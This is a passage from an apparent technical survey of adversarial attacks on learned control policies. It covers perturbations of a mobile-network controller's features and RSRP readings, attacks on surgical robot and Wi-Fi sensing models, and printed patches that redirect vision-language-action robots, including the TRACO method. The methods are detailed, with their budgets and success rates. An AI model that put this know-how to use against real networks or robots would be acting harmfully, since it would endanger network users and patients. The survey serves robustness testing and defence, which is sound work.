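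A larger input often gives an attacker more ways to change a policy's behavior. In *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control*, Dabholkar, Hare and colleagues (2023) attacked policies that direct simulated battles in the game StarCraft II. The policies read a map image of 256 by 256 pixels and a list of 287 other numbers. For three of the four trained policies, small FGSM perturbations of the image alone did about as much damage as perturbing both inputs, while perturbing only the list did little. The image has 228 times as many values as the list, but size may not be the whole explanation, because the image also shows where the troops are.

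In the mobile network, the attacker can also make the features inconsistent with one another. In the formulas of Orhan and colleagues, the capacity totals do not depend on which connection the controller is considering. There is one total for each cell and one for each phone, so 56 of the 124 features are the same in every unperturbed candidate graph. The attacker can raise a cell's total in one graph and lower it in the next. Within a single graph, the sum of the cells' totals must also equal the sum of the phones' totals, because each sum counts every link once. An attacker who raises all the cell totals and lowers all the phone totals creates features that no set of readings could produce.

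A linear approximation shows why separate changes are so powerful. Let $g_T$ be the gradient of the target candidate's score with respect to its features, and $g_L$ the gradient for the candidate currently in the lead. If the attacker can perturb the two graphs separately, the gap between their scores can shrink by up to

$$\epsilon\,\bigl(\lVert g_T\rVert_1 + \lVert g_L\rVert_1\bigr),$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values. If the same perturbation has to go into both graphs, the gap can shrink by only

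$$\epsilon\,\lVert g_T - g_L\rVert_1.$$

With two features and gradients of (1.0, 0.8) and (0.9, 1.0), these come to $3.7\epsilon$ and $0.3\epsilon$. A shared perturbation raises or lowers both scores together, so most of its effect cancels. The real candidates pass through the same network and share most of their connections, so their gradients are probably similar too. A false RSRP reading is closer to the shared case because it enters every candidate graph.

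### The effect on the mobile network

Balakrishnan and colleagues ran this attack on their five simulated deployments, using PGD with full knowledge of the policy's weights. The coverage rate fell steadily as the budget grew, to a minimum of 0.16 gigabits per second at $\epsilon = 0.064$, a drop of 48%. The strongest-cell rule achieves about 0.2 gigabits per second, so the attack left the worst-served users with a rate about a fifth lower than under that rule.

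The experiment does not compare the attack with random errors of the same size in the controller's features, so random errors of 6% in every input might have caused some of the loss. The published results also have no error bars to show how much the 48% would vary from one network to another.

### One fixed perturbation or a new one at every step

Computing a new perturbation for every observation takes time and requires the attacker to read the current data. An attacker can instead compute one perturbation in advance and add it to every observation, which takes less computation. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Learned Policies for Surgical Robotic Tasks*, compared the two methods on a surgical robot in a laboratory. The robot either moved a piece of foam representing dead tissue into a container or pushed a needle through artificial tissue.

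The attacks target three policies that learned from human demonstrations: ACT, Diffusion Policy and $\pi_0$. Each takes the robot's joint positions and a 224 by 224 pixel colour image as input. The attacker knows the policy's weights and changes only the image, after the camera has captured it. The perturbed features are therefore the image's 150,528 pixel values.

For the fixed perturbation, the attacker uses the training images to find a single change that, on average, moves the policy's actions as far as possible from the demonstrated ones. The PGD attacker instead starts afresh with each image and pushes the action away from the one the policy would have taken. If both attackers had the same loss $J$ and budget, and searched perfectly, the fixed perturbation could never do better on average:

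$$\max_{\delta}\,\mathbb{E}_x\,[J(x+\delta)] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_x\,\bigl[\max_{\delta} J(x+\delta)\bigr].$$

On the left, one $\delta$ has to work for every image $x$. On the right, each image gets its own.

Jin and colleagues ran ten trials for each combination of task, policy and attack. The table gives the number of successful trials:

| Task and policy | No attack | Random noise | Fixed perturbation | PGD |
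|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foam, ACT | 9 | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| Foam, Diffusion Policy | 9 | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| Foam, $\pi_0$ | 7 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Needle, ACT | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Needle, Diffusion Policy | 7 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Needle, $\pi_0$ | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Total out of 60 | 43 | 40 | 17 | 0 |

With only ten trials, the drop from 9 to 6 for ACT on the foam task could easily be chance. The totals are much clearer. Random noise had almost no effect, the fixed perturbation prevented more than half of the successes, and PGD prevented all of them.

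The main text gives no value for $\epsilon$, so these results can't be compared with the 0.064 in the mobile network. It reports how similar the altered images were to the originals, on a scale where 1 means identical. In the needle task, PGD's images scored 0.91 to 0.94 and those with the fixed perturbation scored 0.97, so some of PGD's advantage may come from making larger visible changes. In the foam task, PGD's images were slightly closer to the originals than those with the fixed perturbation, but PGD still did more damage.

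PGD was also slow. In the foam task it took 84 milliseconds per image against ACT, about 3 seconds against $\pi_0$ and 4.6 seconds against Diffusion Policy, while loading the fixed perturbation took 0.1 milliseconds. In an informal test, nine students watched recordings of the robot under attack and pressed a key when something looked wrong. On average they reacted to PGD after 1.8 seconds and to the fixed perturbation after 6.3 seconds. Jin and colleagues attribute the difference to PGD's computation, which visibly slowed the video.

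The attacks were much better at making the task fail than at controlling the robot. When Jin and colleagues tried to push one joint in a chosen direction using PGD, the joint's movement changed by about 1% or less, and often in the wrong direction. Even so, the policies under attack completed the foam task in only 2 of 30 trials.

### Why not change the action directly?

An attacker who controls the application could send out a bad decision without changing the inputs. *Exploiting and Securing ML Solutions in Near-RT RIC* describes a malicious xApp that can both rewrite the shared database and send control signals to the network's equipment, so an attacker using it would not need PGD. Gleave and colleagues, in *Adversarial Policies*, do not assume any such access. They train an opponent whose behaviour in a simulated contest confuses the victim, without editing anything the victim observes.

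However, an attacker with access to a system's data can't always issue commands. In the attack by Chiejina and colleagues, the malicious xApp changes only the database, and the legitimate xApp then makes the harmful decision. Jin and colleagues also assume the attacker can't command the robot or modify its controller. Digital attacks are relevant wherever a system's commands are better protected than its data.

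An attacker may also want to stay unnoticed. A command from an unauthorised program is suspicious, whereas a poor decision by the usual policy may look like an ordinary mistake. Dabholkar and colleagues chose a budget of 0.1 because it greatly reduced the reward and, in their judgement, changed the map too little for a human auditor to notice. But a small budget does not guarantee secrecy. Chiejina and colleagues found that people could see the difference in spectrograms perturbed by only 0.03. In the mobile network, a monitor outside the xApp could recompute the features from the RSRP readings and detect any mismatch.

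For someone testing a policy, the digital attack is most useful as an upper reference for weaker attackers. *Rogue Cell* (2025), for example, studies an attack by an untrusted cell, which has no control over the software that runs the policy. Let $M$ be the set of measurements such an attacker could produce, and let $F$ be the processing that turns measurements into features. If every result of $F$ lies within the digital attacker's permitted set $B(x)$, then

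$$\max_{m \in M} J(F(m)) \;\le\; \max_{x' \in B(x)} J(x').$$

A policy that withstands every perturbation in $B(x)$ therefore also withstands this attacker, but a policy that fails against some perturbation in $B(x)$ may still withstand this attacker. The 48% drop does not predict how much damage someone outside the software could do, and attacks through the same controller's RSRP readings did at most about half as much.

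The inequality covers the loss at one decision, not the return over a whole run. It holds only if the digital budget is large enough to contain every feature change the weaker attacker could cause, and PGD may miss the worst perturbation in the set. In the mobile network, a false RSRP reading can also change which phones the controller reassigns, an effect that no change to the features can produce.

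Ordinary security measures can also block the access a digital attack needs. Balakrishnan and colleagues suggest running the xApp in a secure enclave, a protected area of the processor that other software can't inspect, and encrypting the data sent to it. The attacker would then have to work without the weights, for instance by using a cloned model, and could no longer alter the features. An enclave would not stop an attacker from disturbing the radio signal before the phones measure it.

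## Attacking the measurement from which the features are computed

An attacker outside the controller's software can only alter the readings from which the software computes the features. Let $P$ be the table of RSRP readings, in decibels, and let $g_k$ be the processing that turns this table into the features of candidate graph $k$. The controller then gives that candidate the score

$$Q(g_k(P)).$$

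A digital attacker searches over the output of $g_k$, while a measurement attacker searches over its input. In the simulated mobile network, that input is the table of at most 300 readings from which all the candidate graphs are computed.

### Differentiating through the processing chain

PGD needs to know how the loss $J$ responds to each reading. With $x_k = g_k(P)$, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_P J = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left(\frac{\partial g_k}{\partial P}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_{x_k} J.$$

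The factor $\nabla_{x_k} J$ is the gradient that a digital attacker would use. The matrix $\partial g_k / \partial P$ holds the change in each feature per decibel of change in each reading. The sum runs over all $K$ candidates because one false reading enters every candidate graph. Once the attacker has reimplemented the processing chain in deep-learning software, the software computes the whole expression automatically.

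The update has the same form as before, but the step size and the budget are now in decibels:

$$P^{n+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon_p}\bigl(P^n + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_P J(P^n))\bigr).$$

The projection returns each reading to within $\epsilon_p$ decibels of its unperturbed value but does not directly limit the features. The features can change as much as the perturbed readings allow, but they remain consistent with one another because the ordinary processing chain computes them from those readings.

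This consistency can cost the attacker a great deal. Suppose a phone receives cell A at 20 decibels above the noise and cell B at 10. Lowering both readings by 3 decibels reduces the estimated capacities by 0.98 and 0.87. Cell A's capacity total therefore falls by 0.98, cell B's by 0.87 and the phone's by 1.85. Suppose also that the loss rises by 0.2 for each unit added to A's total, by 0.3 for each unit added to B's, and by 0.4 for each unit taken from the phone's. A digital attacker who could move the three totals by the same amounts would raise both cells' totals and lower the phone's, which raises the loss by

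$$0.2 \times 0.98 + 0.3 \times 0.87 + 0.4 \times 1.85 = 1.20.$$

The measurement attacker can't do this, because raising a reading raises both the phone's total and the cell's. The attacker's best choice is to lower both readings, which raises the loss by only 0.74 − 0.20 − 0.26 = 0.28.

As in the digital attack, the attackers' copy of the chain ends in a softmax instead of a choice of the highest score. Balakrishnan and colleagues say that this makes the entire chain differentiable. But the controller's design contains another step that is not differentiable, the threshold of about 3 decibels that Orhan and colleagues use to decide which phones to reassign. A phone whose two strongest readings are 20 and 16 decibels keeps its cell. If an attacker changes them to 19 and 17, the phone joins the group awaiting reassignment.

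The gradient doesn't reflect the effect of reclassifying a phone, because the classification stays the same until the gap crosses the threshold. With a budget of 9 decibels, an attacker can widen or narrow the gap by up to 18 decibels, enough to reclassify many phones, but PGD would do so only by chance. A search that also tried to cross the threshold might do more damage. Balakrishnan and colleagues don't report whether they reclassified the phones using the false readings.

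Some attackers can reach only part of the network. To model them, the attack uses a *mask*, a table $m$ with ones for the phones within reach and zeros for the rest:

$$P' = P + m \odot \delta.$$

Here $\delta$ is the perturbation, and $\odot$ multiplies the tables entry by entry. Missing readings have a similar effect, because Balakrishnan and colleagues set them to minus infinity, which corresponds to zero capacity, and adding decibels doesn't change them. In the simulations of Orhan and colleagues, each phone reports only its current cell and the three closest ones. Under that rule, an attack could change at most 200 of the 300 entries.

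### The effect of a decibel on capacity

The decibel scale is logarithmic. Adding 10 decibels multiplies a power by 10, and adding 3 roughly doubles it. For a reading $p$ decibels above the noise, the controller's capacity estimate and its slope are

$$c(p) = \log_2\bigl(1 + 10^{p/10}\bigr), \qquad c'(p) = 0.332\,\frac{10^{p/10}}{1 + 10^{p/10}}.$$

On a strong link, each decibel is worth about a third of a bit. (The unit is bits per second for each hertz of bandwidth.) On a very weak link, it is worth almost nothing. The table shows how far an attacker can move the estimate with 3 or 9 decibels:

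| Honest reading | Capacity | +3 dB | −3 dB | +9 dB | −9 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 dB | 6.66 | +0.99 | −0.98 | +2.98 | −2.89 |
| 10 dB | 3.46 | +0.93 | −0.87 | +2.87 | −2.28 |
| 0 dB | 1.00 | +0.58 | −0.41 | +2.16 | −0.83 |
| −10 dB | 0.14 | +0.12 | −0.07 | +0.71 | −0.12 |

A uniform budget in decibels therefore allows very different changes in the features. Raising the 20-decibel link by 3 decibels adds 0.99 bits, while the link at −10 decibels must rise by 10.7 decibels to gain as much. Lowering the weak link has little effect at any budget, since it has only 0.14 bits to lose. The weak link changes more relative to its own capacity, which nearly doubles with 3 extra decibels, but the controller's features are sums over links, so the absolute change matters.

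These differences do not directly affect the direction of a PGD step. The slope $c'(p)$ is always positive, so it never changes the sign of the gradient, and PGD moves strong and weak readings by the same number of decibels. Equal steps make sense under a max norm, because changing one reading uses none of the budget for another. Under an L2 limit, the attacker would use more of the budget on strong links.

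### The damage to the mobile network

Balakrishnan and colleagues express the budget as a *perturbation-to-noise ratio* (PNR). In their experiments, they let each RSRP reading change by up to that many decibels and raised the budget in steps of 3 decibels. At 9 decibels, an attacker with full knowledge of the weights cut the coverage rate by about 13%, compared with about 10% for an attacker using a surrogate model. The largest loss they report for an attack on the readings is 25%.

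The controller started at about 0.31 gigabits per second, so these white-box losses leave it with about 0.27 and 0.23. Balakrishnan and colleagues say that the strongest attacks almost erase its advantage over the strongest-cell rule. On these rounded figures, however, the controller is still about 15% ahead of the rule's rate without an attack, even after a 25% loss.

Part of the explanation may be that the rule improves under noise. When Balakrishnan and colleagues added uniform random errors to the RSRP readings and averaged over eight draws, the rule's coverage rate rose, although the network's total capacity fell. They attribute the higher coverage rate to a more random assignment, which shares the cells more fairly. The attack on the learned controller reduced the coverage rate but left total capacity unaffected, so an operator who monitored only total capacity would miss it.

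The learned controller faced calculated errors and the rule faced random ones, so this comparison doesn't show that the controller is less robust. An attacker could also mislead the rule by lowering a phone's strongest reading by 9 decibels and raising the target cell's by the same amount. The rule would then pick the target over the other cell whenever their original readings were less than 18 decibels apart. The published results don't include a test of the learned controller with random errors, so they don't show how much of the 13% depends on calculating the perturbation.

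The masked attack can change every reading within reach by 20 decibels, a factor of 100 in power. Attacking 10 of the 50 phones cut the coverage rate by 15%, and attacking 20 cut it by 22%. Beyond 20 phones, the loss grew more slowly. Phones outside the mask can also lose capacity, which probably helps explain why a partial attack has such a large effect. If an attacker moves ten phones to a cell that already serves eight, each of the original eight gets an eighteenth of that cell's capacity instead of an eighth, although their readings are unchanged.

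The result also depends on which phones the attacker can reach. There are more than 10 billion ways to choose 10 phones out of 50, but the study reports only one curve. Ten phones near the edges of cells could cause a loss of more than 15%.

### Comparing the digital and physical budgets

The digital attack cut the coverage rate by 48%, about twice the largest loss from altered readings. The two attacks also differ in their units, the changes they allow and the access they require, so this comparison does not show that the processing chain halves the damage.

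Because the two attackers' budgets are in different units, it can be hard to tell which attacker can change a feature more. In the earlier example, the phones' capacity totals run from 0 to 25, and a phone with the four readings in the table above has a total of 11.26. Raising all four readings by 9 decibels adds 8.72, or 0.35 on the scale from 0 to 1. The digital attack had its largest effect with a budget of 0.064, which for this phone corresponds to slightly less than 2 decibels. The ranges are invented, because Balakrishnan and colleagues don't publish theirs. With ranges like these, however, the measurement attacker at 9 decibels could move this feature more than five times as far as the digital attacker and still did only about a quarter of the damage.

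The digital attacker can perturb each candidate graph separately, which makes up for its smaller range. A false reading affects all the graphs, so much of its effect on the differences between their scores cancels out.

To compare the attacks fairly, a tester has to express both budgets in the same space. Let $M$ be the set of reading tables within the decibel budget. The largest change these tables can cause in any scaled feature is

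$$\epsilon^* = \max_k \max_{P' \in M} \bigl\lVert g_k(P') - g_k(P) \bigr\rVert_\infty.$$

This is the smallest digital budget that contains every feature change the measurement attacker could cause in those graphs. For this controller, calculating it takes only two passes through the processing chain for each candidate. With the connections in a graph held fixed, every feature rises or stays the same when a reading rises, so the extremes occur when all the readings are at their upper limits or all are at their lower limits.

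A digital attack with budget $\epsilon^*$ would show how much the extra freedom adds to the damage. The tester could then remove that freedom in stages, first by requiring the same perturbation in every candidate graph and then by requiring features that some table of capacities could produce. All the attacks should use the same loss, the same deployments and enough steps for the damage to level off. The comparison would not account for access, because control of the xApp can't be expressed in decibels. An operator has to judge separately how likely each kind of intrusion is.

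In *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing*, Gopalakrishnan and Hailes (2025) made a more controlled comparison on a different task. They attacked neural networks that recognise people's activities or identities from *channel state information* (CSI), a detailed record of how a Wi-Fi signal changes on its way to the receiver. All their attacks alter the CSI in software, with the same limit on the perturbation's energy. In the constrained version, the projection also spreads the perturbation across neighbouring frequencies, smooths it over time and gives it the same correlations between antennas as the unattacked signal.

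In activity recognition, these constraints reduced the average success of white-box attacks from 53.5% to 27.1% on one dataset and from 75.4% to 19.3% on another. The averages cover very different settings, and the 53.5% average has a standard deviation of 44.6 points. Attempts to make a network mistake one person for another rarely worked with or without the constraints. On one dataset, the constraints raised the average success from 2.2% to 5.4%. They cannot have made the best possible attack stronger, because any perturbation that satisfies them is also allowed under the energy limit alone. The increase must come from chance or from a search that missed better perturbations.

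### Changed readings and a raised noise floor

The mobile-network experiments are entirely simulated. A program changed the numbers in the RSRP table, and no one transmitted an interfering signal. Whether an attacker could produce the same numbers by radio depends on what PNR means, and Balakrishnan and colleagues describe it in incompatible ways. They define it as the ratio of the perturbation's power to the receiver's noise power, but apply it as a limit on the change in each RSRP reading. Elsewhere they say the attack raises the noise floor by PNR decibels.

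In the earlier example of a phone that receives cell A at 20 decibels and cell B at 10, a PNR of 9 decibels means that the perturbation has 7.9 times the power of the noise.

| Disturbance | Cell A | Cell B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 dB | 10 dB | 10 dB |
| Attacker changes each reading by up to 9 dB | 11 dB | 19 dB | −8 dB |
| Noise floor rises by 9 dB | 11 dB | 1 dB | 10 dB |
| Perturbation's power adds to both readings | 20.3 dB | 12.5 dB | 7.8 dB |

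Only the first of these disturbances, which is the one used in the experiments, makes B look stronger than A. A higher noise floor lowers the signal-to-noise ratio for every cell the phone receives, so in the capacity formula it has the same effect as lowering all the phone's readings by 9 decibels. An attacker who raises the noise floor chooses one number per phone instead of six and can only make the links look worse, just as the traffic-signal attacker can only lengthen queues.

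The last row follows the definition of PNR literally. If the disturbance is unrelated to the cell's signal, the powers add, and cell A's reading rises from 100 to 107.9 times the noise, an increase of only a third of a decibel. Balakrishnan and colleagues note that received power is typically a few tens of decibels above the noise, so a 9-decibel PNR in this sense would barely affect most readings. To raise any reading by 9 decibels, the added power would have to be 6.9 times the signal's. The disturbance can lower a reading only if it cancels part of the signal, which requires the two waves to arrive out of step.

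The perturbations in the experiments are therefore a better model of someone who edits RSRP reports than of someone who jams a radio. An attacker on a link between the cells and the controller can see the unaltered readings before choosing which to raise and which to lower. Each phone sends its readings through the cell that serves it, so an untrusted cell like the one in *Rogue Cell* might be able to alter its own phones' reports. With 50 phones and six cells, each cell serves about eight phones on average, close to the ten in the smaller masked attack.

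The simulated attacker also has an advantage in timing. The attack's formula gives a new table of false readings for each connection decision, but the controller assigns several phones in turn after one handover request. If the controller uses the same set of reports for all those decisions, a real attacker would need one false table for all of them. That table would probably do less damage, like the fixed perturbation on the surgical robot.

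### Perturbations sent over a radio channel

Researchers who attack radio classifiers have studied these physical limits more closely. They measure how often a classifier assigns the wrong label, not how much a policy loses over a run, so their percentages can't be compared with losses in coverage.

Much of the early work used the phrase "over the air" for signals that passed through a mathematical model of a channel. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Modulation Classifier over Wireless Channels* (2020) models how a perturbation fades and weakens before it reaches a receiver that identifies the type of a transmission. *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers* (2020) reports that a perturbation designed for one receiver's channel affects only that receiver, and develops a common perturbation to fool several at once. Someone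 jamming 50 phones would also have to account for many channels, because each phone has its own.

The closest early precedent for the RSRP attack is the simulation by Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based mmWave Beam Prediction in 5G*. Their victim is a neural network that receives the signal strengths of 12 narrow radio beams and predicts the best of 24. The attacker perturbs the 12 readings, with knowledge of the network's weights. The budget is a *perturbation-to-signal ratio* (PSR), which compares the perturbation with the received signal instead of the noise. In decibels, for the same perturbation,

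$$\text{PNR} = \text{PSR} + \text{signal-to-noise ratio}.$$

A PNR of 9 decibels is thus a PSR of −11 decibels on a link with a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 decibels, and a PSR of 19 decibels on a link with a ratio of −10. Between −40 and −20 decibels of PSR, the calculated attack reduced the network's accuracy much more than random noise did, but at higher PSRs the two had similar effects. Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues point out that the attack works even with fluctuations too small for typical hardware to resolve. But on a real phone, limited resolution could erase these fluctuations before they reached the network, so a realistic copy of the processing chain should also round the readings.

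Sandler, Relich and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time Over-the-air Adversarial Perturbations for Digital Communications using Deep Neural Networks*, also sent perturbations through real radio channels, using software-defined radios. Their perturbations work for a class of signals, so the attacker doesn't need to know the particular signal in advance, and a device other than the original transmitter can emit them. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Practical Vulnerabilities of Machine Learning-based Wireless Systems*, identified two main obstacles to practical attacks: the attacker's device is not synchronised with the legitimate one, and the channel changes the perturbation.

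In *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how poor timing weakens attacks on models that identify devices from small imperfections in their radio signals. The signals were recordings from real hardware, but the perturbations were added in software. Since an attacker must detect a packet before disturbing it, the beginning of the packet stays clean. A fixed perturbation with this delay was less effective than a complete, perfectly aligned one, but more effective than an unaligned one. PGD has a stricter timing requirement, because the attacker needs the unperturbed input to calculate the perturbation. For the mobile network, the attacker would need the whole RSRP table before the phones had finished measuring it.

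Kim, Panchagatti and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Remote Adversarial Attack against Wi-Fi-based Human Activity Recognition for Privacy Protection*, tested a perturbation in real time over a radio link. The attacker is a Wi-Fi router that protects its users. Devices estimate channel state information (CSI) from a known training signal that the router sends, and the router alters this signal so that a device can't recognise what people nearby are doing. With a perturbation at about 40% of the signal's power, more than half of the attacks succeeded, and 99.7% of data packets still arrived.

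The receiver's antennas all share the training signal, so the router can't choose the error at each antenna separately. With two antennas at each end, the ideal disturbance has four values at each frequency, but the router controls only two, so it transmits the closest approximation it can. A radio attack on the cell-assignment controller would have a similar limit. One transmission can disturb many phones' readings at once, so an attacker with a few transmitters couldn't choose 300 errors independently.

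An attacker can't easily use the chain rule to carry gradients from the readings back to the transmitted signal. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes describe a receiver's gain control and synchronisation as highly non-differentiable, so they attack the CSI after the receiver has produced it. To test the mobile-network controller against a radio attacker, a researcher could simulate the transmission, each phone's channel and the phone's measurement process, and search over transmitted signals with gradient-free methods. The attacker would then change the readings only through the transmitted signal, and the budget would be a limit on transmitted power.

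## Attacks that pass through a real camera or change the scene

Someone without access to a policy's software can still attack the policy by placing a printed pattern in its camera's view. The attacker chooses the pattern, but the pixels that reach the policy also depend on the printer, the light, the camera's position and angle, and anything that moves in front of the pattern, including the robot's own arm.

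### Three meanings of "physical"

A "physical" attack can mean one that alters a sensor reading, one that alters a scene the sensor then reads correctly, or one that digitally alters the input to a real robot, like the surgical robot that Jin and colleagues attacked. Tests on a real robot with altered input show how bad actions affect real motors and materials, but not whether any object in the room could have produced the altered pixels. Attacks on readings and scenes are often tested only in simulation, so an attack described as physical may never have been tested on hardware.

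*Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Pan and colleagues, 2019) sorts attacks by the part of the decision process they change: the observation, the action or the environment's dynamics. Its summary lists twelve attacks and marks only the one on dynamics as physical, since an attacker could change a road surface without touching the car's software. *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation* credits a 2022 version of this work with attacks on physical robots. The experiments in the 2019 version were all run in simulation, on two Atari games, two robots and a driving simulator.

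### Any change within a limited area

A max-norm budget suits an attacker inside the software, who can add 0.03 to every pixel. Someone with a printer can't do that to a whole room, but can put any colour on a sheet of paper. Patch attacks therefore limit the area of the change instead of its size. If $M$ is a mask with ones where the patch appears and zeros elsewhere, the policy receives

$$x' = (1-M)\odot x + M\odot p, \qquad 0 \le p \le 1.$$

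The patch's colours $p$ replace the original pixels. PGD's projection now only has to keep each colour between 0 and 1.

*Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses both kinds of limit. It attacks *vision-language-action* models, policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. The global attack can change every pixel value by up to 8/255, or 0.031, while the patch covers about 3.5% of the image in one of the simulators.

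At these settings, the two limits allow similar amounts of total change. A patch can change each value it covers by a maximum of 0.5 to 1, depending on the original colour. Averaged over the whole image, that maximum is 0.018 to 0.035. But the patch's maximum L2 norm is three to six times that of the global attack, because squaring gives more weight to concentrated changes.

A patch can also be too small to work well. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested patches of different sizes in simulation. Patches covering 1% of the image or less had a modest effect. At 2% of the image, the robot failed in 77% of runs, and at 5% it failed in 99%.

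### Averaging over many views

A patch that works from one angle may fail from another. Attackers deal with this through *expectation over transformation*, which averages the gradient over many simulated views. One PGD step then runs as follows:

1. Draw a batch of camera images $o_i$ and random transformations $t_i$, such as changes in the patch's angle and brightness.
2. Render the current patch into each image, which gives $C(o_i, p, t_i)$.
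3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the patch's colours for each image.
4. Average the gradients, take a step in the direction of the average's sign, and clip the colours to the permitted range.

As a formula, for a batch of $n$ images,

$$p^{k+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\Bigl(p^k + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\Bigl(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_p J\bigl(C(o_i,p^k,t_i)\bigr)\Bigr)\Bigr).$$

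Suppose the gradient for one colour value is 3 when the camera faces the patch and −2 in each of two views from the side. An attack designed for the front view would raise that value. An attack that averages the gradient over all three views lowers it, because the average is −1/3. This loses some effect from the front but gains more from the two sides combined.

The rendering has to be accurate for the gradient to be useful. Ye and colleagues used a *homography*, a 3-by-3 matrix, to convert positions on a flat patch to positions in the camera image. To model colour changes, they printed a reference chart, photographed it with the robot's camera and fitted a cubic polynomial to the difference between the original and photographed colours. They applied this mapping to every colour during the search. They also added random brightness changes and noise to represent variations in lighting and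 image capture.

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *One Patch, Many Policies*, had to attack two camera views at once, one overlooking the table and one from the robot's wrist. They render the same 25-centimetre square patch into both images, with the same random rotation, brightness and contrast. At each pixel they compare the depth of the patch with that of the scene, so that an object in front of the patch hides it. Hidden parts contribute nothing to the gradient. The patch is a grid of 50 by 50 cells, each 5 millimetres wide, with three colour values per cell, so the attacker has 7,500 values to choose. They update these values with Adam, a common training algorithm, instead of PGD's sign steps.

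Xiao and colleagues averaged the gradient over the first frames of a run and used it to compute one perturbation, which they added to every later frame. In the driving simulator, 10 frames appeared to be too few for a good estimate, while 60 gave a reasonably strong attack.

### Views that depend on the robot's own actions

A robot under attack moves differently, so it sees the patch from positions that no recording of its normal behaviour contains. Ye and colleagues built their method, TRACO, around this problem. The user asks for one task, and the attacker wants the robot to carry out another. Earlier attacks fitted the perturbation to recordings of the robot doing the attacker's task. TRACO alternates between fitting and running:

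1. Run the frozen policy with the current perturbation and the user's instruction, and record the states it reaches.
2. At selected states, give the policy the unaltered image and the attacker's instruction. The resulting action becomes the target for that state.
3. Take PGD steps that bring the policy's action, under the perturbation and the user's instruction, closer to the target.
4. Run the policy again and repeat.

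TRACO selects the states by comparing the arm's position with a successful run of the attacker's task. It finds the last checkpoint before the arm strays from that run by more than a set distance (4 centimetres in one simulator) and separates that checkpoint from the earlier ones. PGD then minimises $\tfrac{1}{2}(\ell_F^2 + \ell_P^2)$, where $\ell_F$ is the error at this checkpoint and $\ell_P$ is the average error at the earlier ones. The gradient is $\ell_F\nabla\ell_F + \ell_P\nabla\ell_P$, so the gradient of the larger error gets more weight. PGD can therefore reduce the error where the robot gets stuck without disrupting the movements that brought it there.

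Refreshing the targets made the attack succeed more often. With the global perturbation on one policy, the robot completed the attacker's task in 43.6% of runs when the targets stayed fixed, 58.4% when TRACO refreshed them at randomly chosen states, and 89.2% when it chose the states by progress. For patches, the corresponding rates were 50.4%, 64.8% and 69.6%.

TRACO improved on an earlier attack much less for patches than for global perturbations. Averaged over five policies, in room layouts that the attacker had not used, it raised the success rate of global perturbations from 43.2% to 75.9%, but raised the rate for patches only from 46.2% to 50.6%. For one policy, it made the patches less effective. The patch covers the same pixels in every image, so the simulations test whether it works as the robot moves through the task, but not whether it works from new angles.

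A patch's success may also depend on the user's exact words. In a second simulator, Ye and colleagues attacked a policy that writes out its reasoning before acting. Their strongest patch redirected the policy in 72.8% of runs with the original instruction but in only 19.6% with a rephrased one. Rephrasing weakened the global perturbations in the first simulator only slightly.

### Is it the pattern or just a patch?

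Any unfamiliar object in view can disturb a robot, so tests of a patch attack should include an ordinary patch for comparison. Han and colleagues count every failed task as a successful attack. In simulation, the OpenVLA policy failed in 23.5% of runs with no patch and in 39.5% with an ordinary picture as the patch. It failed in every run with their optimised patch.

Their patches look natural because they are generated with a *diffusion model*, which turns noise into a picture in small steps. The attack starts from an ordinary picture, adds noise and then removes it over 200 steps. At each step it also nudges the image towards one that makes the policy produce a chosen action, such as standing still. To keep the result natural, it mixes in 20% of the image that the original picture would have produced at that step. This restrains the search in a way similar to PGD's projection, but without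 a fixed limit on how much any pixel can change.

Han and colleagues also found that the robot's action matched the one the attacker chose 25% of the time with no patch and 82% with the optimised patch, so the attack usually produced the intended behaviour as well as a failure. A version that estimates its gradient from the policy's actions, without access to the weights, caused failures in 86.0% of runs. Another attack with the same access caused failures in 42.3%, barely more than the ordinary picture did.

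Han and colleagues label a second set of results "physical". The failure rates were 100% with access to the weights and 79.3% without it. They made these patches using a policy trained on recordings from real robots, but still measured the failures in simulation.

Liu and colleagues included a random patch in their tests. They optimised their patch on one policy, FastWAM, and used it unchanged on four others. Each figure below is the share of 400 simulated runs in which the robot completed its task, for the stronger of their two patches on average:

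| Policy | No patch | Random patch | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM | 95.50% | 62.25% | 32.50% |
| LaWAM | 99.00% | 92.25% | 36.75% |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.50% | 86.00% | 38.75% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.25% | 87.50% | 50.00% |
| $\pi_0$ | 93.00% | 76.25% | 26.00% |

The random patch accounts for 33 of the 63 percentage points lost on FastWAM, but only 7 of the 62 lost on LaWAM. Without the random-patch comparison, a reader would attribute far too much of the FastWAM loss to the optimised pattern.

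The patch's effect also depended on its position. In these tests the patch lay beneath an object that the robot had to move. When Liu and colleagues put the same optimised patch elsewhere on the table, FastWAM's success rate rose to between 73% and 86%, higher than with a random patch under the object. In tasks with two objects to move, they placed the patch under the second. The robot completed the whole task in only 7 of 300 runs, but in 90% of the failures it had already moved the first object correctly. An attacker could therefore move the patch to disrupt a different part of a task, without computing a new one.

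### Printed patches on real arms

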